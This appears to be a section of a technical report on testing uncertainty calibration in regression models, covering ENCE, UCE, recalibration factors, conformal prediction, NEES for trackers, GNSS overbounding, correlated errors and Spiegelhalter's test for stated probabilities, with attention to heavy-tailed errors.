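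An ordinary accuracy score can't replace this check. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any score that rewards honest forecasts, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Training on such a score can therefore leave the tail wrong. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found this with three kinds of model, from a simple linear one to a flexible neural network, for wind speeds at 124 British stations. All three failed the tail check above 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of the measurements exceeded.

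Wessel and colleagues then trained the linear model with an added penalty for tail miscalibration. This reduced their measure of tail miscalibration by 65% but nearly tripled their measure of overall miscalibration, although the forecasts still looked reasonably well calibrated overall. The linear model's forecasts are always truncated normal distributions, so widening them enough to fit strong winds also makes them too wide for ordinary winds.

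## Do binning and recalibration remove the problem?

A few items with very large stated uncertainties can dominate the variance comparison. If an evaluator sorts the test items by stated uncertainty and cuts them into bins, those items all end up in the last bin and cannot affect the other bins. The most common statistic computed from such bins is the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE).

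Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, introduced ENCE because uncertainties that contain no information can pass a check over the whole test set. In their example, all the true values come from one normal distribution, but the model gives each item a Cauchy distribution (a Student's t distribution with ν = 1) of random width. If the widths are drawn suitably, the probability integral transforms are exactly uniform. Binning exposes the fault because items with large stated uncertainties have the same errors as items with small ones.

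### How ENCE and UCE work

To compute ENCE, the evaluator sorts the items by u and cuts the list into bins with equal numbers of items. Each bin has a root mean variance, RMV = √mean(u²), and a root mean squared error, RMSE = √mean(E²). ENCE is the average over the bins of

|RMV − RMSE| / RMV

which is the absolute value of each bin's RCE. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, used a relative of ENCE called the uncertainty calibration error (UCE). It omits the square roots and the division, and averages

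|mean E² − mean u²|

with each bin weighted by its number of items. The bins cover equal ranges of u² instead of equal numbers of items.

Suppose a camera states an uncertainty of 1 m for half the cars in a test set and 3 m for the other half.

| Bin | RMV | RMSE | Contribution to ENCE | Contribution to UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cars | 1 m | 1.2 m | 0.20 | 0.44 m² |
| Hard cars | 3 m | 2.4 m | 0.20 | 3.24 m² |
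| Average | | | 0.20 | 1.84 m² |

The ZMS for the whole set is 1.04 because the miscalibrations in the two halves nearly cancel. ENCE shows that the uncertainties are off by 20% in each half. The hard cars account for 88% of the UCE, although the relative miscalibration is the same in both halves.

Heavy tails make the UCE less reliable. In the earlier example, 999 cars had an uncertainty of 1 m and one car in fog had an uncertainty of 100 m. Ten bins of equal width would put the car in fog alone in the last bin and the other 999 together in the first, so the UCE would barely test calibration by group. The car in fog would add 9.9 m² to the UCE if its error were 10 m and 30 m² if its error were 200 m.

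Published ENCE values are not always comparable. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the name ENCE for a version without the square roots, which would give 0.40 instead of 0.20 for the camera above. A model can also have a low ENCE when its uncertainties are uninformative, since one that assigns every item the same uncertainty can score close to zero if that uncertainty is the right size. Levi and colleagues therefore report both ENCE and how much the stated uncertainties vary.

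### What binning does to the tails

Items in the same bin have similar uncertainties, so they get similar weights in the variance comparison, and each bin's RCE gives almost the same information as its ZMS. The exception is the last bin, which contains the whole upper tail of u. With 20 bins of 50 cars, the foggy car gives the last bin an RCE of 0.88 or −1.00, depending on its error. This adds only 0.04 or 0.05 to ENCE because the other 19 bins are unaffected.

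Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found this pattern in the molecular energies. Several very large errors fell in the bin with the largest uncertainties and raised ENCE when there were few bins. With more than about 20 bins, their effect averaged out. Using more bins makes ENCE steadier, but the evidence about the bin with the largest uncertainties is as poor as before.

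Binning does not remove the tail of the errors. Within a bin of equal uncertainties, the error E is a constant times D, so if D has a heavy tail, the errors in every bin have one too. Each bin also has far fewer items than the whole set. In a bin of 100 items, the standard error of the mean squared z-score is 0.14 if the z-scores are normal and 0.28 if they follow a t distribution with ν = 5. Both values are about seven times as large as they would be for 5,000 items. A single z-score of 10 in such a bin roughly doubles the mean square and makes the uncertainties look about 30% too small. Pernot concluded that when errors have heavy tails, ENCE and tests of the ZMS within bins are as unreliable as the RCE.

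Binning by an input feature, such as molecular mass, does not remove the tail of u, because any mass group can contain a few molecules with very large uncertainties. Those molecules then dominate the group's RCE.

### A calibrated model does not score zero

The RCE has a target of 0 because positive and negative deviations cancel on average. The ENCE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins add up, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score.

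The size of that score follows from the standard error. In a bin of k items with normal errors, the mean squared error varies by a fraction √(2/k), so its square root varies by about half that. The average absolute value of a normal variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation. With n items in B bins, k = n/B, and therefore

ENCE of a calibrated model ≈ 0.56 × √(B/n)

Pernot's simulations gave the same factor. For 5,000 items in 36 bins, a calibrated model has an ENCE of about 5%. Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the ENCE for the same model.

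ENCE is more reliable when uncertainties are badly wrong in one direction. If they are all 25% too large, nearly every bin deviates the same way, and the score hardly depends on the number of bins. When miscalibration is small, ENCE mostly measures noise. Many studies, including *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, use 15 bins, but no number of bins gives a calibrated model a score of zero.

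Pernot proposed computing ENCE with several different numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of the number of bins, and extending a straight line back to zero bins. To pass, *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) requires the 95% interval for the line's value at zero to include 0, and it advises using at least 30 items per bin. For the molecular energies, ENCE with 15 bins was about 5%, but the line's value at zero bins was 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The remaining miscalibration was small but statistically significant.

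This test needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution as long as ENCE grows in proportion to √B, but with very heavy tails ENCE grows more slowly. For t errors with ν = 3, the typical error of a mean square shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of items, so ENCE grows roughly as the cube root of B. Plotted against √B, ENCE then follows a curve that flattens out, and a straight line fitted to that curve meets the axis above zero, so a calibrated model could fail the test. The points on the plot also come from the same errors binned in different ways, so an ordinary confidence interval for the fitted line, which treats the points as independent, is probably too narrow.

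### Simulated reference values

Another solution is to calculate the ENCE that a calibrated model would have. The evaluator keeps the stated uncertainties, replaces each error with a random one drawn from the error model E = u × D, and computes ENCE for the simulated data. The average over thousands of repetitions is the simulated reference value. If it lies inside the bootstrap interval for the real ENCE, the model passes.

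The evaluator has to choose a distribution for D, and Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, tested how much this choice matters. The reference value followed the formula above for normal errors, but was about 0.004 + 0.78 × √(B/n) for errors from a t distribution with ν = 6. With 5,000 items in 50 bins, this gives 0.082 instead of 0.056, which is nearly 50% higher.

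He then applied both versions to the nine chemistry and materials sets, using 20 bins. Three of the results were:

| Set | ENCE (95% interval) | Reference, normal errors | Reference, t errors with ν = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 (0.084 to 0.153) | 0.056, fail | 0.082, fail |
| 3 | 0.097 (0.074 to 0.101) | 0.058, fail | 0.083, pass |
| 7 | 0.066 (0.045 to 0.085) | 0.026, fail | 0.038, fail |

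The choice of distribution changed the result only for Set 3. Its z-scores are close to normal, so the failure is more credible than the pass. The other eight sets failed either way, but for six of them, the t distributions fitted to the z-scores had ν below 4.5. The reference values for those six should be higher than the ones for ν = 6, which makes some of their failures less certain.

The bootstrap intervals are also doubtful. Resampling adds noise within each bin, which raises ENCE. In all nine sets, the resamples had a higher average ENCE than the original data, by up to 0.044. Pernot's bootstrap method is meant to correct for this, but for Set 3 the shift is 0.024, about a quarter of that set's ENCE.

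Pernot recommends this workflow for validating any calibration statistic:

1. Check that the statistic suits the data, especially if the errors or uncertainties have heavy tails.
2. If the statistic has a known target, as the ZMS does, test whether its bootstrap interval contains the target.
3. If it has no known target but the distribution of D is known, simulate a reference value from that distribution and test against it in the same way.
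4. If the distribution is unknown, simulate reference values from at least two, such as a normal distribution and a t distribution with ν = 6. If they differ by more than their simulation error, do not use the statistic for validation.

ENCE fails the last step because its reference values depend strongly on the distribution, and replacing the RCE in each bin with the logarithm of the ZMS does not reduce that dependence. Pernot would use ENCE only to compare results on datasets of the same size with the same bins.

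### The benchmark that recommends ENCE

Wibbeke and colleagues viewed ENCE more favourably. In the hardest version of the test described earlier, in which they deliberately spoiled predictions, they multiplied the predictions by factors rising from 0.9 to 1.1 and the uncertainties by factors falling from 1.1 to 0.9. ENCE detected this in nearly all the datasets. Detection was least frequent in the two smallest, which have 164 and 206 items, and they advise using at least 500 to 1,000 items with about ten bins.

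They also recommend the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which was the most stable measure in repeated runs. It starts with the average width of the stated intervals, divided by the range of the true values. If coverage is below its target, usually 95%, the criterion multiplies this width by

1 + e^(50 × (target − coverage))

The CWC multiplier is about 2.6 at 94% coverage and 13 at 90%. It jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as coverage drops below the target, so a calibrated model's score can double by chance. But the size of a miss doesn't affect coverage, so extreme errors disturb CWC much less than they disturb ENCE.

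The benchmark and Pernot's study are compatible because they tested different uses of ENCE. Wibbeke and colleagues compared ENCE before and after deliberately degrading the same predictions, so they needed no target value, and much of the random noise was common to both measurements. Pernot asked whether a single ENCE value can show that a model is calibrated. The benchmark supports using ENCE to detect that a model has become worse, at least when errors are normally distributed.

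It provides no evidence about heavy tails, because the errors were all normal and the stated uncertainties had no heavy upper tail. If a calibrated model has 1,000 test items in ten bins and an ENCE of 0.056, a single z-score of 10 would raise the ENCE to about 0.09, roughly as much as making every uncertainty 7% too small would. Pernot's results should carry more weight on this question. When errors are heavy-tailed, a ranking of models by ENCE needs a check that no single item determines the order.

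### Recalibration by a single factor

An evaluator who finds a fault will usually want to correct it. Laves and colleagues explain why neural networks tend to understate their uncertainty: they learn it from errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data. The simplest correction multiplies every stated uncertainty by the same factor,

s = √ZMS

computed on a separate calibration set. This is the factor that minimises the normal negative log-likelihood. On four medical imaging tasks it worked reliably, while a small neural network trained to do the correction tended to overfit the calibration set. The true values in those tasks all lay between 0 and 1, which limits how large an error can be.

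The factor has the same weakness as the ZMS, but an extreme z-score in the calibration set changes every uncertainty the model outputs afterwards, whereas one in a test set distorts only that test's report. If 999 of the 1,000 items in a calibration set have normal z-scores with a mean square of 1, for example, the correct factor is 1.

| Remaining z-score | ZMS | Factor s | Actual coverage of later 95% intervals |
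|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 96% |
| 30 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 11.0 | 3.3 | practically 100% |

In the last row, a system such as the runway monitor would treat a misfit of five standard deviations as one of 1.5, and could miss a real fault. In the elastic tensor data, five of the 5,905 items raise the ZMS to about 820, which would make the factor 29.

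The factor can also be too small. If the squared z-scores follow the earlier two-value example, 61% of calibration sets of 5,000 items contain none of the rare large values. In those sets the ZMS is 0.5 instead of 1, so the factor is 0.71 and every later uncertainty is 29% too small. A check on the calibration set cannot reveal this, because the correction makes that set's ZMS exactly 1.

Using a separate recalibration factor for each bin of stated uncertainty confines the effect of one extreme value to a single bin, but the effect there is larger. With 10,000 calibration items, one item with a z-score of 30 raises a common factor from 1 to 1.04. With 40 bins of 250 items each, it raises its own bin's factor to 2.1 and leaves the other 39 unchanged.

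In *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2023) tried this method on the molecular energies, whose uncorrected uncertainties were nearly twice as large as they should have been. Calibration by stated uncertainty was best with 20 to 40 bins, but average calibration on new molecules was worst at around 40. Calibration by molecular features needed at least 50 bins to match a standard alternative, so no number of bins achieved good calibration by both stated uncertainty and molecular features.

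### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the average of squared z-scores with a quantile. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The evaluator computes |E|/u for each of m calibration items and sorts the results. For 95% intervals, the multiplier q is the value at position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up. The interval for a new item is the prediction ± q × u.

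With 1,000 calibration items, q is the 951st smallest value. If the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items, its value of |E|/u is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so it is no larger than q with probability 951/1,001, or 95.005%. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, even if its variance is infinite. Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result does not apply because it concerns means.

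A single extreme z-score has little effect on q. In the example above, replacing an ordinary z-score with one of 100 moves q from about 1.96 to 1.97, but raises s from 1 to 3.3. q would be the same if the extreme value were a million instead of 100.

Some systems need a standard deviation rather than an interval. Levi and colleagues give the example of the Kalman filter, a common tracking method that weights observations by their variance. For these systems, an evaluator could use q/1.96 as the correction factor. If the z-scores follow a t distribution with ν of at least 4, q/1.96 is within 2% of the correct factor, because ±1.96 standard deviations then contain close to 95% of the errors. At ν = 3 it is about 6% too small, and for other distributions it can be less accurate still.

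### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new items. Among calibration sets of 1,000 items, the actual coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard items, so intervals may cover nearly all the easy ones and far fewer than 95% of the hard ones. Computing a separate q for each class of inputs gives a guarantee within each class, but a class needs at least 19 calibration items for a finite 95% interval and 999 for a 99.9% interval. Ho and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every possible input is infeasible. They trained a network to adjust the multiplier to each atom's surroundings, giving more weight to large errors. This matched the actual errors better but lost the coverage guarantee.

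The guarantee also doesn't control which side the misses fall on. All 5% could be cars closer than the near end of the interval, which is the dangerous side for a braking system. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) points out that when only the upper tail is heavy, allowing more misses there can make intervals much shorter. A developer who wants short intervals therefore has a reason to put the misses where they are largest. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) gives a method for controlling each side separately, though its intervals were slightly less efficient in a financial application.

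Checks based on coverage do not measure how far a value falls outside the interval, so a 95% conformal interval does not limit how large the worst 5% of errors can be.

The argument about equal chances also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new item with any calibration item would not change the probabilities. Calibrating a camera in clear weather and then using it in fog violates this condition, and coverage can fall well below 95% however many calibration items there were.

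## Do these results carry over to safety-critical systems?

Most of the calibration data in the earlier sections comes from chemistry and materials science, where a wrong prediction rarely hurts anyone. Measurement errors in medicine and physics also have heavy tails, even after division by the stated uncertainties. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities. The true values are mostly unknown, so Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). If one laboratory reports 10 ± 3 and another 20 ± 4, the result is 10/5 = 2.

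If the uncertainties were correct and the errors normal, about one pair in 1.7 million would differ by more than five combined uncertainties. The actual shares were far larger. Student's t distributions described the differences reasonably well.

| Field | Pairs that differ by more than 5 combined uncertainties | Fitted ν |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 2.0 |
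| Particle physics | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 0.00006% | infinite |

All four fitted values of ν are below 4, so averages of squares such as the ZMS would be unreliable in these fields. Counting the pairs that differ by more than a set number of combined uncertainties still works. In medicine, 18% of pairs differed by more than two combined uncertainties, compared with 4.6% for normal errors.

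Some of this disagreement comes from real differences between studies rather than measurement error. Medical trials differ in their patients and in how they define an outcome, which probably explains the largest inconsistency in the medical data, in fever rates after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. Experience helps in some fields but not others. For the six national laboratories that took part in the most comparisons, ν was about 10 for physical standards such as mass and length, but about 2 for chemical analyses such as the amount of mercury in salmon.

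People, rather than learned models, stated the uncertainties in Bailey's data, but the study still matters for testing models because the "true value" in a test set is often a measurement, which can be wrong. The largest disagreement between laboratories in the data appears to be a simple mistake by one laboratory, which reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram.

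### Normalised estimation error squared

A tracking system estimates several quantities at once, such as the position and velocity of a drone. It states its uncertainty as a covariance matrix P, which contains the variance of each error and the degree to which the errors vary together. Engineers check it with the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

Here e is the list of errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the NEES is the sum of their squared z-scores. Otherwise it also depends on their direction. Suppose a tracker reports a standard deviation of 1 m both east and north, with a correlation of 0.8. A miss of 1 m east and 1 m north gives a NEES of 1.1, while a miss of 1 m east and 1 m south gives 10, because the positive correlation makes that combination less likely.

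When a calibrated tracker estimates d quantities, its NEES averages d, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The usual test also assumes normal errors, so that the sum over independent runs follows a chi-square distribution. With four quantities and 50 runs, the average should then lie between 3.25 and 4.82 in 95% of tests. If the errors instead follow a multivariate t distribution with ν = 5 and the correct covariance, the standard deviation of the average is 2.6 times as large as it would be with normal errors, and the test would reject far more than 5% of these calibrated trackers.

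Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck (2025) note in *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions* that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the average NEES, as they do in the ZMS. They divide the average NEES by d, so the target is 1. In their example, one run has a value of 0.01 and another has 1.99, which average exactly 1. But both are ordinary single values for a calibrated tracker, so they would reveal a fault only if each were an average over many runs.

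A large stated variance can also mask bias. If every estimate is off by a constant b and the true variance is σ², the average NEES is still 1 when the stated variance is σ² + b². With σ = 1 and b = 3, a stated variance of 10 passes the NEES check. However, the mean z-score has a magnitude of 0.95 instead of 0, so an evaluator can detect the bias by checking the mean z-score as well as the mean square.

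One alternative, the noncredibility index, replaces the average of ratios with an average of logarithms. *Evaluation of Robust Point Set Registration Applied to Automotive Doppler Radar* (2022) describes it as a response to the misleading arithmetic average. For each run, the evaluator computes the NEES with the stated covariance and again with the true one, then takes the absolute difference of their base-10 logarithms. The index is ten times the average difference. A variance 100 times too large counts as much as one 100 times too small. The index is also much less sensitive to extreme values than the average NEES. If one run in 1,000 has a stated variance 10,000 times too small, the average NEES for a single quantity rises by about 10, while the index rises by only 0.04. But to compute the index, the evaluator must know the true error covariance and any bias. Engineers can estimate these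 by simulating one scenario many times, whereas an ordinary test set has only one error for each input.

Walker and colleagues propose the generalised uncertainty calibration error (GUCE), which works with ordinary test sets. It extends the UCE to several quantities by comparing the average stated covariance matrix in each bin with the average of eeᵀ. They report that the GUCE detected a biased model that the NEES missed. However, binning cannot reveal a bias that the stated variance offsets equally in every bin. In their experiment, the bias was 1.5 and the stated variance was 3 instead of 1. The mean squared error was therefore 3.25, only slightly more than the stated variance, and much of the GUCE's value was probably sampling noise. Heavy tails should also distort the GUCE, as they do the UCE, but the experiments used only normally distributed errors. Their advice to use several measures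 together is sound if at least one of them tests for bias.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) describes a simulated drone tracker in which bias caused two checks to give opposite results. The average NEES was 23.29 instead of the expected 4, so the tracker was seriously overconfident. A related statistic compares each new measurement with the tracker's prediction of it and can be computed without knowing the drone's true position. It averaged 0.55 instead of the expected 3, which suggests that the stated uncertainties were too large.

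The tracker's range measurements were all about 8 m too short, with a spread of only 2.3 m. Each new measurement therefore agreed with the prediction from earlier ones, and the tracker's estimated uncertainty shrank even though its position was wrong. Gurung and colleagues also blame heavy-tailed errors in the measured direction and correlations that the tracker does not account for. They point out that rescaling the measurement uncertainty cannot correct both statistics, because it moves them in the same direction. A tracker in service usually has no true positions to compare with, so its operators would see only the statistic that compares measurements with predictions, which would look reassuring.

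### Overbounding in aircraft navigation

When an aircraft navigates by satellite, its receiver computes a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed only with a tiny probability. According to *WAAS PAN Report 95* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, one type of guided approach is available only while the protection level is below 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* explains the usual calculation, which multiplies the stated standard deviation of the error by a factor from the normal distribution. For a probability of one in ten million, that factor is 5.33.

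If the true errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, this distance will be much too short even when the standard deviation is correct. Engineers therefore use a wider distribution, called an overbound. On each side, it must put at least as much probability beyond every distance x as the true distribution does.

Suppose 99% of a receiver's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the other 1% are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 m. The overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24, so the calibrated standard deviation is 1.11 m.

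| Stated standard deviation | ZMS | Protection level for one in ten million | How often the error exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 m | 1.00 | 5.9 m | 1 in 425 |
| 4.15 m | 0.07 | 22.1 m | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 m | 0.05 | 26.6 m | 1 in a billion |

The calibrated value passes the ZMS check, but its protection level fails more than 20,000 times as often as it should. With 4.15 m, the normal distribution is wide enough down to a probability of one in ten million, and with 5 m it is an overbound at every distance. Both larger values necessarily fail the calibration check by a wide margin. Overbounding also differs from tail calibration, which requires the stated and actual tail probabilities to match. An overbound may overstate the actual probabilities by any amount.

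A protection level that is too large reduces availability, because the aircraft cannot use the approach even when its position is accurate. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, using an hour of satellite data from Hong Kong. The vertical position errors averaged 0.41 m and never exceeded 2.89 m. But a standard method based on normal distributions needed a standard deviation of 3.54 m and a bias allowance of 4.50 m to cover the tails of the range errors. Li and colleagues replaced the centre of the bound with a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak, and kept normal tails. This reduced the vertical protection levels by 48% on average.

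Errors stayed within the protection levels throughout the hour, but those levels are meant to fail only once in a billion times. The bounds came from 4,562 range errors. Even if these were independent and none exceeded a given size, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,500 errors exceed it. Both methods assume that beyond the data the tails are no heavier than normal, and the tighter bound leaves less margin if that assumption is wrong. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* acknowledges that the error distribution at such small probabilities is unknown and that its tails are often fatter than normal.

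Satellite navigation records contain heavy-tailed errors. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) reports a largest range error of 29.2 m, although no satellite had a root mean square error above 2.12 m. The largest error was therefore at least 13 times the root mean square error for that satellite, which practically never happens when errors are normally distributed. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) found heavy tails for every Galileo satellite but only some GPS satellites. Most of one Galileo satellite's errors were within 2 m, but its largest was 26 m. The paper describes the accuracy figure that Galileo broadcasts to users as likely to be an extremely conservative bound.

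### Checks for learned medical and driving systems

These records describe instruments rather than neural networks. They make heavy tails a reasonable assumption for a medical or driving model, but only the model's own z-scores can show how heavy its tails are. Current advice for one class of medical models does not include that check. The guide by Harris and colleagues covers models that estimate quantities such as blood pressure from the light sensors in wearable devices. For numerical predictions it lists five measures:

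- ENCE
- coverage
- the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed coverage at several levels
- the average width of the intervals
- the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole stated distribution with the true value

The guide warns that outliers can distort ENCE and suggests plotting the stated variances against the errors to find them. Adding the ZMS and a list of the largest z-scores would take little extra work.

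The CRPS is less sensitive to extreme errors than squared measures are. For a normal prediction with standard deviation u, a very large error E adds roughly |E| − 0.56u to the total. An error of 100 standard deviations therefore adds about 99u, whereas it adds 10,000 to the sum of squared z-scores. The average CRPS has a finite standard error as long as the variance of the errors is finite, but no single value indicates good calibration. Harris and colleagues describe a value near zero as a sign of reliable uncertainties, yet a perfectly calibrated normal prediction scores 0.56u on average, which is 4.5 mmHg for a blood pressure prediction with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. Accurate predictions can also score low when their uncertainties are wrong.

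For driving, engineers can apply the NEES to any system that outputs a position and a covariance, as in the radar study. A camera that feeds an emergency brake also needs an upper limit on its error, so a developer might widen its uncertainties as navigation engineers do. The evaluator then has to know whether the developer meant to report a standard deviation or an overbound, because a ZMS of 0.05 is a fault in the first case but may be correct in the second. Widening has a drawback here too, since a car that allows for a 27 m error at every moment would brake for vehicles that pose no danger.

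### Correlated errors

The intervals for all these checks are calculated as if test items were independent, but successive measurements from a moving system usually are not. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and the correlation between errors is 0.95 for neighbouring images and is multiplied by 0.95 for each further image between them. If the z-scores are normal, the 10,000 images it takes in about 17 minutes give an estimate of the ZMS only as precise as 512 independent images would. A nominal 95% interval calculated without allowing for the correlation would contain the true value about 34% of the time, so about two-thirds of calibrated cameras would fail the check.

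More images from the same drive add little independent evidence. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) advises averaging the NEES over many runs because a single run is not an adequate test. An evaluator using a bootstrap can resample whole drives or whole patients instead of single items. Bailey similarly resampled whole quantities with all their measurements, because drawing single measurements without a correction gave uncertainties that were too small. With drives as the independent units, the sample may be 20 drives instead of 200,000 images, and one drive in fog can dominate the average.

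Correlated errors also make the system overconfident if it treats them as independent. For example, if it averages the distances estimated from 100 camera images of a stationary car, each with an error of 1 m, it will calculate an uncertainty of 0.1 m. With the correlation above, the correct uncertainty is 0.56 m, and the ZMS of the averaged distances would be about 31, even if the uncertainties of the single images were all perfectly calibrated.

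Overbounds have the same weakness. The position error is a weighted sum of the errors from several satellites, and Li and colleagues assume that these errors are independent when they combine the bounds. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* includes estimates of correlation over time in the error model, so that the bounds still hold when a receiver combines measurements taken at different times.

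### Changed conditions

A test set can also be too uniform. Bailey notes that repeated measurements with one instrument have lighter tails (ν between about 3 and 9) than most comparisons between separate experiments. Measurements with one instrument share most of their hidden faults, so they agree even when they are all wrong. Likewise, a model's errors on a test set from one camera in one city may have lighter tails than its errors in other cars and places.

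Some of these faults are hard to foresee. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, nobody realised that local trains were affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and changed the magnetic field. Physicists could not have included this effect in their stated uncertainty, and repeating the measurement under the same conditions would not have exposed it.

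New patients cause a similar problem for medical models. Harris and colleagues tested blood pressure models on patients who had also supplied training data, and separately on patients who were all new to the model. Recalibration improved the uncertainties of some models in the first test. The uncertainties were least reliable for new patients, and recalibration generally did not help them. A device maker who splits recordings at random, so that each patient appears in both the training and test data, would test the model only on the easier case.

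How often difficult conditions occur matters as much as whether they occur. Suppose a camera is calibrated in clear weather, but its errors in fog are ten times as large as its stated uncertainties imply. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, a clear-weather test gives a ZMS of 1, while the true value across all driving is 1.99. Coverage falls only from 95% to 94.2%, assuming normal errors in both conditions. Testing fog separately would reveal the fault in a few dozen independent drives, but only if the evaluator knows to look for fog.

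## What changes when the output is an answer with a stated probability?

Most evaluations of language models mark each answer as right or wrong. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the model's stated probability that its answer is right. The same notation covers any yes-or-no forecast, with Y = 1 if the event happens. The prediction is p, so the error is E = Y − p. This error always lies between −1 and 1, so raw errors cannot have a heavy tail.

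The stated probability also determines the uncertainty. If an answer is right with probability p, the variance of Y is p(1 − p), so u² = p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Both sides of the variance comparison are now bounded, which makes it more reliable than the ZMS, because the ZMS divides by p(1 − p), which can be very close to zero.

### Spiegelhalter's test

Since Y is either 0 or 1, Y² = Y. Expanding the square gives E² = Y − 2pY + p², and subtracting u² = p − p² leaves

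E² − u² = (1 − 2p)(Y − p)

The sum of the right-hand side over all items is the numerator of Spiegelhalter's test, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 1986. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the full statistic:

z = Σ(1 − 2p)(Y − p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p))

For a calibrated model and a large test set, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a model fails the test at the 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96. The denominator of z contains only the stated probabilities, so the evaluator needs no bootstrap. Suppose a model states 0.9 for 1,000 answers and 850 are right. The mean squared error is 0.13 instead of the 0.09 expected under calibration, and z is 5.3. A positive z means that the stated probabilities are too extreme.

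Bounded errors also make guaranteed intervals practical. With 5,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±0.019, compared with ±1.9 in the earlier example with errors of up to 10.

The test cannot detect miscalibration at p = 0.5, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. The error is either +0.5 or −0.5, so its square is always 0.25. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of a thousand answers and all of them are correct, its RCE is still exactly 0 and its ZMS is exactly 1.

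Faults on opposite sides of 0.5 can also cancel. Suppose half of a model's answers have a stated probability of 0.3 and are right 40% of the time, and the other half have a stated probability of 0.7 and are right 80% of the time. The factor 1 − 2p is 0.4 for the first half and −0.4 for the second, so the expected sum is zero. Comparing the average stated probability (0.5) with the share of right answers (0.6) shows the fault. Lane describes an experiment in which a calibrated classifier was deliberately spoiled. Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of the damage than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts in bins.

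### Why the ZMS becomes fragile

The squared z-score of an answer can take only two values, (1 − p)/p if the answer is right and p/(1 − p) if it is wrong. At p = 0.9, a right answer gives 0.11 and a wrong one gives 9. The average is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. It is also 1 for every other p, so 1 is still the correct target for the ZMS.

The spread around that target depends heavily on p. The average of Z⁴ is

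p × (1 − p)²/p² + (1 − p) × p²/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

and subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, gives

variance of Z² = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4

| Stated probability p | Z² if the answer is wrong | Variance of Z² | Variance of E² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.1 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 97 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 997 | 0.001 |

For a normal error, the squared z-score Z² has a variance of 2. For an answer with stated probability p, the variance is lower than 2 when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, and far higher when p is near 0 or 1. The ZMS weights all items equally, which is a poor choice here because the items with the smallest uncertainties have the most variable squared z-scores. The variance comparison weights each squared z-score by p(1 − p), which gives those items almost no weight.

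If the stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) is infinite, and so is the variance of Z², even when every stated probability is correct. The probability that Z² exceeds x is then 1/(1 + x)², so the z-scores have the same tail exponent as a Student's t distribution with ν = 4. The tails are heavier if the model puts more of its probabilities near 0 or 1.

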